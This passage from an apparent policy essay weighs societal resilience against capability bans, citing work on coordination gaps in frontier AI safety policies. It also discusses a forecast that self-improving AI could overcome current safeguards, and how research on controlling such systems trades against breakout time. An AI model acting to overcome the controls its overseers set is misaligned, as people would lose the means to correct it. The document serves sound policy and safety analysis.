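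Resilience helps whether or not a ban holds. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that governments can improve it without extraordinary powers, but acknowledges that they have been reluctant to invest in it. One explanation, which Mengesha gives in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, is that the benefits are spread across society while the costs fall on a few organisations. He finds that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on prevention and neglect what to do when it fails. He suggests copying arrangements from nuclear safety and pandemic planning, in which organisations agree in advance how they will respond and have a permanent forum for coordinating.

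A ban could make such investment more urgent by giving it a deadline. If governments expect a capability to reach small groups in four years, they know roughly how long they have to make DNA screening universal or replace insecure software. Without that work, the ban would only postpone the harm.

This approach assumes that people can prepare for the danger. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will enter a cycle of self-improvement within two to ten years and become capable enough to overcome obstacles that now seem secure. If so, safer software and DNA screening would offer little protection. People would instead need to use the time the ban provides to learn how to control such a system, or to decide never to build it.

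Research on control might go faster with more capable models to study. AI Impacts suggests that time is more useful when models are close to the dangerous level, because researchers then understand the problem better. A limit just below that level would give them the most useful models but leave the shortest breakout time.
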